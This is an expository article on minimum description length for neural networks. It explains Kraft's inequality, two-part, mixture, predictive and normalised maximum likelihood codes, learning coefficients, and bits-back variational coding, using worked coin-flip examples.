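# Minimum description length for neural networks: variational and prequential code lengths

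## Measuring a model by the length of a code

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between models of a data set. It selects the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the data using it. A more complicated model can describe the data in fewer bits, but the model itself usually takes more bits to describe.

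Nobody can compute that total exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it, mainly with a variational or a prequential code. A variational code encodes the network's weights as uncertain quantities and then encodes the data. A prequential code predicts each item from the items before it and adds up the losses. Both rely on a correspondence between probabilities and code lengths that is much older than either code.

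A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classification network takes an image and returns a probability for each possible label. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network gives high probability to the correct labels of the examples in a training set. Users want good predictions on other images, so they hold out a test set and measure the errors on it. A network overfits when it does well on the training set but much worse on the test set, because its weights reflect accidents of the training examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples and still do well on the test set, which is one reason to want a better measure of their complexity than the number of weights.

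### Alice, Bob and the cost of a label

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) frame the problem as communication between two people. Alice has a set of images and their labels, and Bob has only the images. Alice must send Bob the labels without error in as few bits as possible. They may agree beforehand on any procedure that does not depend on the labels.

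Suppose first that there are only three possible messages, a, b and c. Alice can write a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob can cut a long run of bits into messages without any commas. Codes with this property are called prefix codes, and short codewords in them are scarce. A codeword of length L uses up a share 2^(−L) of all longer bit strings, namely the strings that begin with it, and the shares of two codewords never overlap. Over all possible messages x, the shares therefore satisfy

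Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

This is Kraft's inequality. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so Alice could not add a fourth message without lengthening one of the three existing codewords.

Non-negative numbers that add up to at most one can serve as probabilities, so every code defines a distribution in which a message of L bits has probability 2^(−L). Conversely, for any distribution P there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits for message x, rounded up to a whole bit. Grünwald (2004) calls this correspondence the most important observation of *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. If Alice encodes the whole sequence of labels as one message, rounding adds at most one bit in total, which researchers ignore. They also ignore the codewords themselves, since only their lengths matter.

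Now let Alice and Bob both hold the same network p, which gives each label y a probability p(y|x) once it has the image x. The code length for n labels is

L = −log₂ p(y₁|x₁) − log₂ p(y₂|x₂) − … − log₂ p(yₙ|xₙ).

Encoding a correct label takes 0.15 bits if the network gave it probability 0.9, one bit if it gave 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01, so a confident mistake adds many bits. The sum of these lengths over the training set is the cross-entropy, or log loss, that people minimise when they train classifiers. Software usually computes it with natural logarithms, in nats, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. Converted to bits, the total training loss is the number of bits Alice would need to send Bob the labels if he already had the trained network.

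Without any network, Alice and Bob can use the uniform code, which gives each of K classes probability 1/K and needs n log₂ K bits for n labels. With ten classes, that is 3.32 bits per label. The 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, take 199 kbits, and the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, take 166 kbits. A method that has found a pattern linking images to labels should need fewer bits than the uniform code.

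### Paying for the weights

A network that gave probability 0.99 to every correct CIFAR-10 label would let Alice encode the labels in about 725 bits instead of 166 kbits. But Bob does not have that network, and he cannot train it himself because he lacks the labels Alice trained it on.

The direct remedy is a two-part code. Alice and Bob agree on a model class, meaning a network architecture with all its possible weights, and on a code for the weights. Alice sends a particular setting θ of the weights and then the labels, coded with the network θ:

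L(two-part) = L(θ) − log₂ p_θ(labels | images).

Alice can choose θ to make the sum small. Suppose one setting of θ takes 50 kbits to send, and the labels then take another 40. A second setting takes 120 kbits, and the labels then take only 5. The second setting fits the training set better, but Alice should send the first because its total is 90 kbits rather than 125.

For real networks, the sum is far larger than the uniform code. Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit number, so a million weights take 32 Mbits, about 200 times the uniform code for CIFAR-10. A better fit can't make up for this, because it can save at most the 166 kbits that the uniform code uses for the labels. At 32 bits per weight, a network with more than about 5,200 weights exceeds the uniform code before Alice sends any labels. For one published network with 92.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier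 put the code length of the weights alone at over 428 Mbits.

Alice can use fewer bits by sending the weights less precisely, but at some point the predictions get worse and the labels take more bits. For well-behaved statistical models with few parameters and much data, Grünwald gives the best precision as roughly half of log₂ n bits per parameter, which is about 8 bits per parameter for the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10. Neural networks do not meet the conditions for that formula, and even if they did, a million weights would still take about 47 times as many bits as the uniform code.

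Engineers who want networks to run on phones compress them further by deleting weights and rounding the rest to a few values. In the results that Blier and Ollivier collected, this still takes over 14 Mbits for CIFAR-10. One other scheme gets below the uniform code. Alice and Bob use a shared random seed to pick a low-dimensional slice of the space of weights, Alice trains inside the slice, and she sends only her position in it. For CIFAR-10 this takes 2,900 numbers, or 92.8 kbits, not counting the bits needed to encode the labels given the network. The network reaches only 70% test accuracy.

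A model is good in the MDL sense if at least one short encoding of it exists, so finding a long code for a good network does not show that the network is a bad compressor. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about naive weight-counting. Counting weights seems to put large networks at odds with MDL, but two decades or more of compression methods suggest that their real complexity is often far lower.

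### Where the principle comes from

In the 1960s Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proposed measuring the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then halts. A very short program can print ten thousand bits that repeat 0001, but for ten thousand tosses of a fair coin there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of tosses. This measure, now called Kolmogorov complexity, is hard to use in practice because no program can compute it for every sequence.

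*Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) replaced the general programming language with a restricted set of descriptions, among which one can actually find the shortest. Because of this restriction, the method will miss some regularities. The number of digits needed to write down an observed time series depends on the model one assumes, and the information theorist Jorma Rissanen chose the model that minimizes this number. The choice covers both the model's structure and its parameter values. According to Grünwald, Rissanen was inspired by Kolmogorov's paper and did not know of Solomonoff's at the time.

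Rissanen held that one should not assume, as much of statistics does, that some distribution generated the data and the task is to recover it. He wrote in 1989 that deductions from such an assumption may be ["entertaining but quite irrelevant to the task at hand"](). He saw a model as a language for describing regularities, and noise as the number of bits still needed to encode the data once the model is given. Alice's message has a definite length whether or not any "true" distribution of labels exists. Grünwald calls this philosophy radical and his own views somewhat milder. He keeps the true distribution as a sanity check, since a sound method should, with enough data, find the model that generated the data if it is one of the candidates.

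### Held-out data as the alternative

Most people who train networks choose between them by holding back part of the data, training each candidate on the rest, and keeping the one with the lowest error on the part held back. Grünwald's earlier paper *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (2000) describes a fuller version, cross-validation, which repeats this over several splits and averages the errors. This approach directly estimates error on unseen data and needs no code for the weights, but it uses up examples that could have gone into training. MDL instead scores a model on all the labels and guards against overfitting by counting the length of the model's description.

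Why should a short description of old labels promise anything about new ones? A standard theorem, restated by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, gives one answer. Take a code for prediction rules, fixed in advance, and n examples drawn independently from one distribution. If the shortest rule that fits all n examples takes k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from that distribution is at most

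(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The theorem holds because a bad rule rarely fits many examples by luck, and Kraft's inequality limits how many short rules there are. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 10,000-bit rule gets a guarantee of about 14% error. A rule of 32 Mbits gets a bound above 400, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed one. The guarantee about new data requires a distribution behind the examples, though code length makes sense without that assumption.

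### Short in which language?

An old objection is that description length depends on the language of description, so changing the encoding can make complex things simple. After looking at her labels, Alice could declare that the single bit 1 stands for that exact sequence, and she could compress any sequence to one bit this way.

That trick fails because Bob must know the code before Alice sees the labels. But the two could have agreed on many different codes, so the wider concern remains. Kraft's inequality limits the problem. At most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so no language can give every rule a short description. And if a second language needs at most C times as many bits as the first to describe any rule, the guarantee above gets worse by at most a factor of about C. However, Yang, Li and colleagues add that the shortest rule may differ between languages. Two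 such rules can disagree on any example outside the training set, even though they agree on every example in it.

Rissanen's later work replaces the arbitrary code with a universal code, a single code for a whole model class that compresses any data nearly as well as the best model in the class. Grünwald argues that this removes the arbitrariness when comparing a finite number of well-behaved model classes, but concedes that some remains in other cases.

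Neural networks fall outside those cases. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that a model class does not determine a code, because Kraft's inequality ties a code to one distribution and a class contains many, so someone has to choose how to turn the class into a single code. Shaw and colleagues prove that there are two-part codes whose best length, for any data, exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This answers the objection in the limit. But with 166 kbits of labels, the unspecified constant may exceed the difference being measured, so the choice of code still matters for networks in practice.

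### Labels that no code can shorten

Almost no sequence of random labels can be compressed by more than a few bits, whatever the description language. Suppose we replace the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels with uniformly random ones. There are 10^50,000 possible sequences, or about 2^166,096. There are fewer than 2^(m+1) descriptions of at most m bits, and each can stand for only one sequence. So fewer than one in a million sequences have a description that saves 21 bits or more. This holds for any code that Alice and Bob fix in advance, including one that makes full use of the images. Blier and Ollivier prove it for arbitrary computer programs.

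Networks can still memorize such labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on random labels without changing the training settings. The networks fitted the training set perfectly, but their error on the CIFAR-10 test set was 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes.

Once Bob has the memorising network, Alice needs to send almost no extra bits for the labels. Her whole message still cannot be noticeably shorter than 166 kbits, so any code for the weights must use nearly all of those bits. Training therefore doesn't shorten her message, because the weights now contain the information that was in the labels.

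Measurements of storage capacity suggest that many image classifiers have enough weights to store the labels. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on uniformly random sequences, whose information content can be calculated exactly, and found that the models stored between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per weight. Similar experiments with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per weight. The rate depends on the set-up, but in both cases capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If image classifiers stored labels at rates in this range, they would need roughly 46,000 to 210,000 weights to store 166 kbits, and many have millions.

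The memorisation experiment also rules out the explanation that networks generalise because training can reach only a simple set of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the set were simple, training error would stay close to error on new data, and both would be high on random labels. Training error on random labels in fact falls to nearly zero, so the set is not simple, yet the same procedure does well on real labels. A measure of what the architecture could fit has the same value in both cases, but the length of Alice's message can differ. With random labels, her message cannot be more than a few bits shorter than the uniform code. With real labels it can, provided she finds a code that does not use 32 bits for every weight.

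## How stochastic complexity is defined

The stochastic complexity of data, relative to a model class, is the shortest code length obtainable when the data are encoded "with the help of" that class. Rissanen had named this quantity by 1986, and Grünwald repeats his definition. It took until 1996, and several different codes, to turn "with the help of" into a formula. This mattered because Rissanen held that once a model reaches the stochastic complexity, nothing more can be learned about the data from the proposed models.

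The codes are easiest to compare on a class with one parameter. Suppose Alice has flipped a coin ten times and got eight heads, and she wants to send Bob the exact sequence. The model class contains every possible coin, indexed by its probability θ of landing heads. A coin θ gives a sequence D with h heads in n flips the probability

p_θ(D) = θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h).

The coin that makes Alice's sequence most probable has θ = 8/10. This value is the maximum-likelihood estimate, written θ̂(D). With that coin, the code length is −8 log₂ 0.8 − 2 log₂ 0.2 = 7.22 bits, compared with 10 bits for sending the flips as they are.

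Alice cannot get by with 7.22 bits, because Bob does not know that the coin to use is 0.8. Nor can the two of them agree on a code that gives every sequence its own hindsight length. By Kraft's inequality the shares 2^(−L) must add up to at most one. Here they add up to

C = Σ_h (10 choose h) (h/10)^h (1 − h/10)^(10−h) = 4.660,

where h runs from 0 to 10 and the binomial coefficient counts the sequences with h heads. Every real code must therefore exceed the hindsight length on some sequences. The excess is the code's regret, and the codes below differ in how they spread it over the possible data.

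### Two-part, mixture and predictive codes

Rissanen started in 1978 with the two-part code. Alice and Bob agree on a grid of coin biases, and Alice sends a grid point and then the flips. With the eleven biases 0, 0.1, …, 1, the grid point takes log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits and the whole message takes 10.68, which is more than it takes with no model. With a coarser grid of four biases, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, Alice uses 2 bits to name 7/8 and 7.54 to send the flips, for a total of 9.54. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, call this method the first and crudest way to represent a model class by a single code.

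It is crude because it wastes codewords. Once Alice names the coin 7/8, Bob could still decode a sequence of ten tails, but Alice would never send it that way, since another coin makes that sequence more likely. Those unused codewords take up shares that other messages could have had. In the eleven-coin code, the shares of the codewords Alice uses add up to only 4.660/11, or 0.42.

A mixture code avoids naming a coin. Alice and Bob choose a prior w, a distribution over the parameters fixed before anyone sees the data, and they average the probability of the data over it:

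L(mixture) = −log₂ ∫ p_θ(D) w(θ) dθ.

The average inside the logarithm is the marginal likelihood, which Bayesian statisticians also use to compare model classes. On a finite grid, the mixture code is always at least as short as the two-part code with the same prior, because the average includes the term for the coin Alice would have named plus the terms for all the other coins. For the four-coin grid, the code length drops from 9.54 to 8.83 bits. With a uniform prior over all coins, the integral for eight heads is 1/495, so the code length is 8.95 bits.

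Alice can also send the flips one at a time. In a predictive code, she and Bob both estimate the coin from the flips already sent and use that estimate to code the next one:

L(predictive) = −Σ_i log₂ p(x_i | θ̃(x₁, …, x_{i−1})).

Bob can compute each estimate θ̃ himself, so Alice never sends a parameter. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces the idea to papers that Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid each published in 1984. The estimate needs some smoothing because, with the plain maximum-likelihood estimate, a head on the first flip would lead Alice to predict heads with certainty, and a tail on the second would then need infinitely many bits.

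A natural smoothed rule predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). The first flip then takes one bit, and a head after one head takes 0.58 bits. Eight heads and two tails take 8.95 bits in any order, exactly the length under the uniform mixture. The lengths match because any distribution over whole sequences factors into predictions of each item from the items before it, and this rule gives the uniform mixture's predictions. For most other model classes, a mixture's predictions don't match those of any single member of the class, so a predictive code built from one estimate at a time gives a similar but not identical length.

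### Normalised maximum likelihood

All of these codes contain a choice that has nothing to do with the data or the class: a grid, a prior or a smoothing rule. The code that Rissanen adopted in 1996 has none. It takes the hindsight probability of every data set and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

p_NML(D) = p_θ̂(D)(D) / C, where C = Σ_D′ p_θ̂(D′)(D′).

The sum runs over all data sets D′ of the same size, each with its own best parameter. This is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution, and its code length is

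L(NML) = −log₂ p_θ̂(D)(D) + log₂ C.

Barron and colleagues define the stochastic complexity as this length and call log₂ C the parametric complexity of the class. For the coin, log₂ 4.660 is 2.22 bits, so the stochastic complexity of Alice's ten flips is 7.22 + 2.22 = 9.44 bits.

NML has the same regret, log₂ C, on every data set, because C does not depend on D. The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov had already shown in 1987 that this makes NML the code with the smallest possible worst-case regret. Any other distribution q over data sets must give some data set a lower probability than p_NML does, because both distributions sum to one. On that data set q's code is longer than NML's, so q's worst-case regret exceeds log₂ C.

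NML also removes the waste in the two-part code. If Alice takes the eleven-coin code and redistributes the shares of the codewords she never uses among those she does use, in proportion to their existing shares, each message becomes log₂(11/4.660) = 1.24 bits shorter. A sequence with eight heads then takes 10.68 − 1.24 = 9.44 bits, which is the NML length. The abstract of Rissanen's 1996 paper describes this step in general terms, as obtaining a sharper code length by removing an inherent redundancy in the earlier two-part codes.

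The last row of this table uses Jeffreys' prior, which for coins is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) and so gives extra weight to very biased coins.

| Code for ten flips | Length, eight heads (bits) | Regret, eight heads | Regret, ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, four coins | 9.54 | 2.32 | 3.93 |
| Mixture, uniform prior | 8.95 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| NML | 9.44 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 9.26 | 2.04 | 2.50 |

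The uniform mixture encodes Alice's actual sequence in half a bit less than NML, but it needs 1.24 bits more than NML if all ten flips come up heads. NML's minimax protection requires some extra code length on ordinary data so that no data set can turn out much worse. If Alice has good reason to think that very biased coins are rare, the uniform mixture is the better choice.

C can also be read as roughly the number of distributions in the class that the data could tell apart. For a class of N distributions, C is at most N, and it equals N only if no data set is possible under more than one of them. The coin class contains infinitely many coins, but with ten flips C is 4.66, as if ten flips could tell apart only between four and five coins. A class that fits almost any data well has a large C, so its good fit to the actual data counts for less.

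Even for coins, NML has the practical drawback of depending on the total number of flips. Grünwald and Roos calculate the normaliser as 5/2 for two flips and 78/27 for three. A sequence that begins with two tails therefore gets probability 0.4 if the message ends there, but 0.397 if a third flip is coming. Alice and Bob need to know how much data there will be before they can code the first item, whereas a mixture with a fixed prior doesn't require this.

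### What each parameter adds

For large data sets nobody needs to carry out the sum C. If the class has k parameters and is well behaved in ways that the next part spells out, then

log₂ C ≈ (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ,

with an error that vanishes as n grows. Here I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's predictions change as the parameters move away from θ, and |I(θ)| is its determinant. With n observations, two parameter values closer together than about 1/√n are practically indistinguishable. The number of distinguishable settings along each parameter therefore grows like √n, and its logarithm is ½ log₂ n bits.

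The integral measures the size of the class and does not depend on how the parameters are written. Balasubramanian (1996), in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, treats the class as a curved surface in the space of all distributions and finds that Fisher information is the natural measure of distance on it. If most members of the class are nearly the same distribution, the surface is small and so is the integral. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to √|I(θ)|, so it gives equal probability to equal areas of this surface. That is why the mixture with Jeffreys' prior comes close to NML without a sum over data sets.

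For a coin, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and the integral of its square root from 0 to 1 is π. For ten flips, the formula gives ½ log₂(10/2π) + log₂ π = 1.99 bits, while the exact value is 2.22. For a thousand flips, it gives 5.31 bits, and the exact value is 5.33.

Dropping every term that does not grow with n leaves

−log₂ p_θ̂(D)(D) + (k/2) log₂ n,

which is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), up to a constant factor in how people usually write it. The two-part, mixture and predictive codes all have the same leading term, provided that Alice chooses the grid, the prior or the estimate sensibly. Rissanen (1986), in *Stochastic complexity and modeling*, gave a reason not to expect a much better code. As Barron and colleagues restate the theorem, no code can have an average excess noticeably below (k/2) log₂ n over the code of the true source, except for sources in a set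 whose volume shrinks to zero. Grünwald nevertheless warns against using BIC on small samples, because the terms it drops can be very large.

Predictive codes keep this leading term under narrower conditions than the other codes do. Grünwald and Roos explain that the result holds for predictive codes only on average, and only if the data come from a member of the class. If the data don't, and the class has one parameter, the term ½ log₂ n is multiplied by the ratio of the data's variance to the variance under the best model. Suppose Alice predicts numbers with bell curves of variance 1 and the data have variance 4. Her predictive code then uses four times as many bits to learn the mean as the formula gives. In general, no estimator that always picks a member of the class can avoid this penalty.

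### Where the conditions fail for networks

The asymptotic formula assumes a fixed number of parameters and a growing data set. The best parameters must stay away from the edge of the parameter space, and the Fisher matrix must be invertible, so that any small change in the parameters changes the distribution. Both C and the integral must also be finite. Neural networks violate these conditions, which changes the answer by far more than a fraction of a bit.

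If all n coin flips are heads, the best coin is θ = 1, at the edge of the range. The regret of the uniform mixture is then log₂(n + 1), which grows twice as fast as the formula predicts. For a thousand heads it is 9.97 bits, against 5.33 for NML. Jeffreys' prior reduces it to 5.81 bits, but stays about half a bit above NML however long the run of heads gets. A classifier that labels all its training images correctly usually has the same problem. Scaling up the weights of its last layer lowers the training loss further by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so no finite setting of the weights is the best one.

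Networks also often have more weights than training examples, and then the sum C stops being informative. If a class of networks can give probability close to one to any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, C has 10^50,000 terms, each about one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained classifiers on random labels, and their results suggest that standard architectures come close to this. The NML length is then about 166 kbits for both real and random labels, the same as the uniform code. NML adds the same log C to the best-fitting network's code length for every labelling, so when the class can fit them all, Alice saves nothing on the real labels.

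The sum is also infeasible to compute for a neural network. For ten coin flips, the 1,024 sequences can be grouped into eleven terms because only the number of heads matters. No such shortcut exists for a network, so computing the sum exactly would require finding the best weights separately for each of the 10^50,000 labellings.

When the data are real numbers instead of labels, C can be infinite. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020) show this for linear regression with n observations and d coefficients in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*. If d exceeds n and the inputs are not degenerate, the coefficients can be set to fit any list of outcomes exactly. The maximum likelihood is then the same for all outcomes, and its integral over an unlimited range diverges. Limiting the range makes C finite, but its value then depends only on the limits chosen,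 not on the model.

The usual remedy is to give up equal treatment of all data sets. Alice multiplies the likelihood by a function v(θ), which she fixes in advance, before she maximises and normalises:

p(D) = max_θ [p_θ(D) v(θ)] / Σ_D′ max_θ [p_θ(D′) v(θ)].

Statisticians call v a luckiness function. The code is short if Alice is lucky, meaning that parameters with a large v fit the data well, and longer otherwise. A luckiness function acts much like a prior, but it need not add up to one, and Alice need not believe that parameters with a large v are likely. She does have to choose v, which brings back the element of choice that NML had removed.

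Dwivedi and colleagues use the penalty of ridge regression, which favours small coefficients, as the luckiness function. They let the strength of the penalty differ between directions in the space of inputs and pick the strengths that minimise the expected excess length over the true distribution's code. With the bits for describing the penalties added, the complexity per observation is

(1/2n) Σ_i log(ρ_i + σ²/w_i²), with i running from 1 to the smaller of n and d.

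Here ρ_i measures how much the inputs vary along direction i, w_i is the true coefficient along that direction, and σ² is the noise variance. There are at most n terms. In simulations with 200 observations and random Gaussian inputs, the complexity grew in proportion to d up to d = 200 and then only like log d, whereas a parameter count would have kept growing linearly. The growth slowed because new coefficients could no longer add terms and could only increase the ρ_i inside the logarithms.

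This is the clearest demonstration that a model with more parameters than data can have a modest description length. The excess length, without the bits for the penalties, also gives an upper bound on the error of the best ridge estimate at the training inputs, measured against the noiseless outcomes. But the formula contains the true coefficients, so in practice Dwivedi and colleagues replace it with an approximation computed from the data. They also leave out the bits needed to state the penalties to finite precision, which would add about (d/2n) log n per observation when d is below n and a term of order log n when d is above n. The results cover linear models and kernel methods, which are non-linear methods that are linear in their coefficients, but not networks that learn their own features.

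### Replacing the parameter count

The most basic obstacle is that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is abx. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. At every setting, Alice can move the weights in some direction without changing the predictions, so the determinant of the Fisher matrix is zero everywhere. The asymptotic formula then takes the logarithm of zero, which gives a complexity of minus infinity.

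Alice could merge a and b into a single weight in this network, but she couldn't if it had a small non-linearity. If the output is a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve, both weights usually affect it. But when a is zero, the output is zero whatever b is. Statisticians call a class singular if it contains points like this, or if different parameters give the same distribution.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out what replaces the parameter count. In the version that Grünwald and Roos report, the Bayesian code length for a singular class is approximately

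−log p_θ₀(D) + λ log n,

where θ₀ is the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, equals k/2 for a regular class with k parameters, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. In singular classes λ is often much smaller than k/2. Watanabe also showed that the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n to leading order. The two results fit together, because λ log n grows by about λ/n when one more example arrives, and a Bayesian predictor spends those extra bits on coding that example.

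Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive the same leading term for a two-part code, which makes it easier to see where λ comes from. Alice and Bob first agree on a finite list of distributions such that every member of the class is within a small distance ε of one on the list. They measure distance by KL divergence, the expected number of extra bits from coding samples of one distribution with a code built for another. To name a distribution from the list, Alice uses

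log₂ (volume of all weight settings / volume of the settings within ε of that distribution)

bits. A distribution that many weight settings produce gets a short name, because Alice can state its weights imprecisely without changing the predictions much. The best ε is proportional to 1/n, since n examples cannot justify finer distinctions.

The length of the name now depends on how fast that volume shrinks as ε does. In a regular class with d parameters, the settings within ε form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). In general the volume behaves like ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Setting ε to a constant over n gives an excess length over the true distribution's code of

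λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded.

Suppose a network has output abx and the true output is zero. Both weights, a and b, lie between −1 and 1, and the inputs are scaled so that the divergence is a²b². The settings within ε lie between four hyperbolas along the two axes and fill a fraction √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) of the square, so λ is ½ and m is 2. With ε = 1/50,000, the name of the distribution takes 5.1 bits. In a regular class that also has two parameters but a divergence of a² + b², the settings within ε form a small disc, and the name takes 16.0 bits.

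Unlike the parameter count, λ depends on the data. For the network a·tanh(bx), it is ½ if the true output is zero but 1 if the data require both weights. A large network could therefore have a small λ on data with a simple pattern and a large one on other data. The experiments with random labels seem to require a measure that behaves this way, but the theorem does not cover them. It assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, a fixed class with n going to infinity, and probabilities that stay above some minimum, which rules out the edge cases above.

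No one knows the true λ of a large language model. Urdshals and colleagues estimated a local version of it by letting the weights move randomly near their trained values and recording how much the loss rose on average. They compared these estimates with a direct test of compressibility on models of up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a public family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. In the test, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a long stretch of training, the number of values needed increased linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in the main comparison.

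That is good evidence that the estimates are related to how precisely the weights must be stated. However, the fits leave out some of the saved copies, and the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings. Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between their estimates and the true values. Even with the correct λ, Alice could not calculate the length of her message, because the theorem leaves the bounded term unspecified, and that term may be large in a network with millions of weights. To get a number of bits for a particular network and data set, researchers go back to the older forms, either bounding the Bayesian mixture with a variational code or coding the labels one after another with a prequential code.

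## The variational code: sending uncertain weights

The Bayesian code length requires an average over every setting of a network's weights, which nobody can compute for a network of realistic size. People can estimate and reduce the variational code length by ordinary training, and on average it is never shorter than the Bayesian one. The variational code came from an attempt to avoid encoding digits of the weights that don't affect the predictions.

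Before 1993, the usual way to count the bits in a network was to round every weight to the same fine precision and code it under a bell curve centred on zero. The number of bits for a weight then grows with its square, so minimising the total length is equivalent to weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, called this "a terrible waste of bits", because many weights can change a lot with little effect on the predictions. They proposed that Alice replace each weight with a bell curve that has its own mean and variance. A wide curve should take few bits to send, but it makes the predictions noisier, so the labels take more bits, and Alice looks for the widths that minimise the sum.

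Alice can send a noisy weight without sending its mean or variance. Sending both, each to some number of digits, would seem to take more bits than sending a precise weight.

### Getting the spare bits back

*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the method to a 1990 paper by Wallace and its name, bits-back coding, to Hinton and van Camp. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a network architecture, a prior w over its weights and a training procedure, including any random seed. They also agree on a very fine grid of weight values, so that every setting θ has a definite probability. Alice has another compressed file to send Bob, and its bits look random. The method has five steps.

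1. Alice trains on the labels D and obtains a distribution q over weight settings. This is her approximate posterior.
2. She uses bits from the other file to draw one setting θ from q, which uses up −log₂ q(θ) of them.
3. She sends θ, coded under the prior, in −log₂ w(θ) bits.
4. She sends the labels, coded with the network θ, in −log₂ p_θ(D) bits.
5. Bob decodes θ and then the labels. He now has everything Alice trained on, so he repeats her training and obtains q. From q and θ he works out which bits led her to draw θ.

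Bob has received part of the other file without Alice sending it separately, so she can subtract those bits from the cost of the labels. The net cost is

−log₂ w(θ) + log₂ q(θ) − log₂ p_θ(D).

A single weight might have 16 possible values, all equally likely under the prior, with four neighbouring values that predict the labels equally well. Alice uses two spare bits to pick one of the four, then sends it in four bits. Bob recovers the two spare bits, so the net length is two bits. If the grid is twice as fine, there are 32 values and eight acceptable ones. Alice sends five bits and Bob recovers three, so the net length is still two. As Honkela and Valpola point out, the net length doesn't depend on the grid's precision, so Alice can make the grid as fine as she likes, whereas in a two-part code each extra digit would make the message longer.

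Averaging the net cost over the settings that Alice might draw gives the variational code length:

L(variational) = KL(q ‖ w) + E_q[−log₂ p_θ(D)].

The first term is the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the prior, and E_q in the second term is the average over weights drawn from q. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe the entropy of q, the average number of spare bits, as a discount for uncertainty. If q puts all its probability on one grid point, there is no discount and Alice is sending a two-part code.

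The same trick deals with redundant weights. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) gives the example of a network whose output stays the same when its weight matrix is rotated. In this example, Alice uses spare bits to choose the rotation, and Bob can recover those bits, so she wastes none on specifying it.

The subtraction is only justified if Bob wants the other file. Without one, Alice would have to send all the bits in steps 3 and 4 and could subtract none of them. This rarely matters to people who use the variational code to measure networks, because they calculate its length without sending anything. But a message of that length is possible, and engineers have built working compressors on the same principle.

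### The gap to the Bayesian code

Alice may use any q she likes, as long as Bob can reconstruct it. To see which one is best, start from Bayes' rule. It gives the true posterior p(θ|D) as w(θ) p_θ(D) / p(D), where p(D) is the marginal likelihood. Replacing w(θ) p_θ(D) with p(θ|D) p(D) in the net cost gives

log₂ [q(θ) / p(θ|D)] − log₂ p(D).

The last term is the Bayesian code length and does not depend on θ. The average of the first term over q is another KL divergence, so

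L(variational) = L(Bayes) + KL(q ‖ p(θ|D)).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The variational length is therefore an upper bound on the Bayesian length, and the two are equal only if q is the true posterior.

Honkela and Valpola give the divergence in this order, but the corresponding equation in Blier and Ollivier has its arguments reversed. To see why the order matters, suppose there are two possible weight settings, equally likely under the prior, and both give the labels the same probability. Each setting then has posterior probability one half. If Alice always uses the first setting, she needs one bit to name it, so her code is one bit longer than the Bayesian code. KL(q ‖ p(θ|D)) equals this difference, but the reversed divergence is infinite because q gives probability zero to the second setting.

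The ten coin flips with eight heads show the trade-off that Alice faces. Under a uniform prior the Bayesian length is 8.95 bits.

| Alice's distribution over coins | Bits for the coin | Bits for the flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior itself, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0 | 14.43 | 14.43 |
| Uniform from 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.74 | 7.59 | 9.33 |
| Uniform from 0.79 to 0.81 | 5.64 | 7.22 | 12.86 |
| The true posterior | 1.08 | 7.87 | 8.95 |

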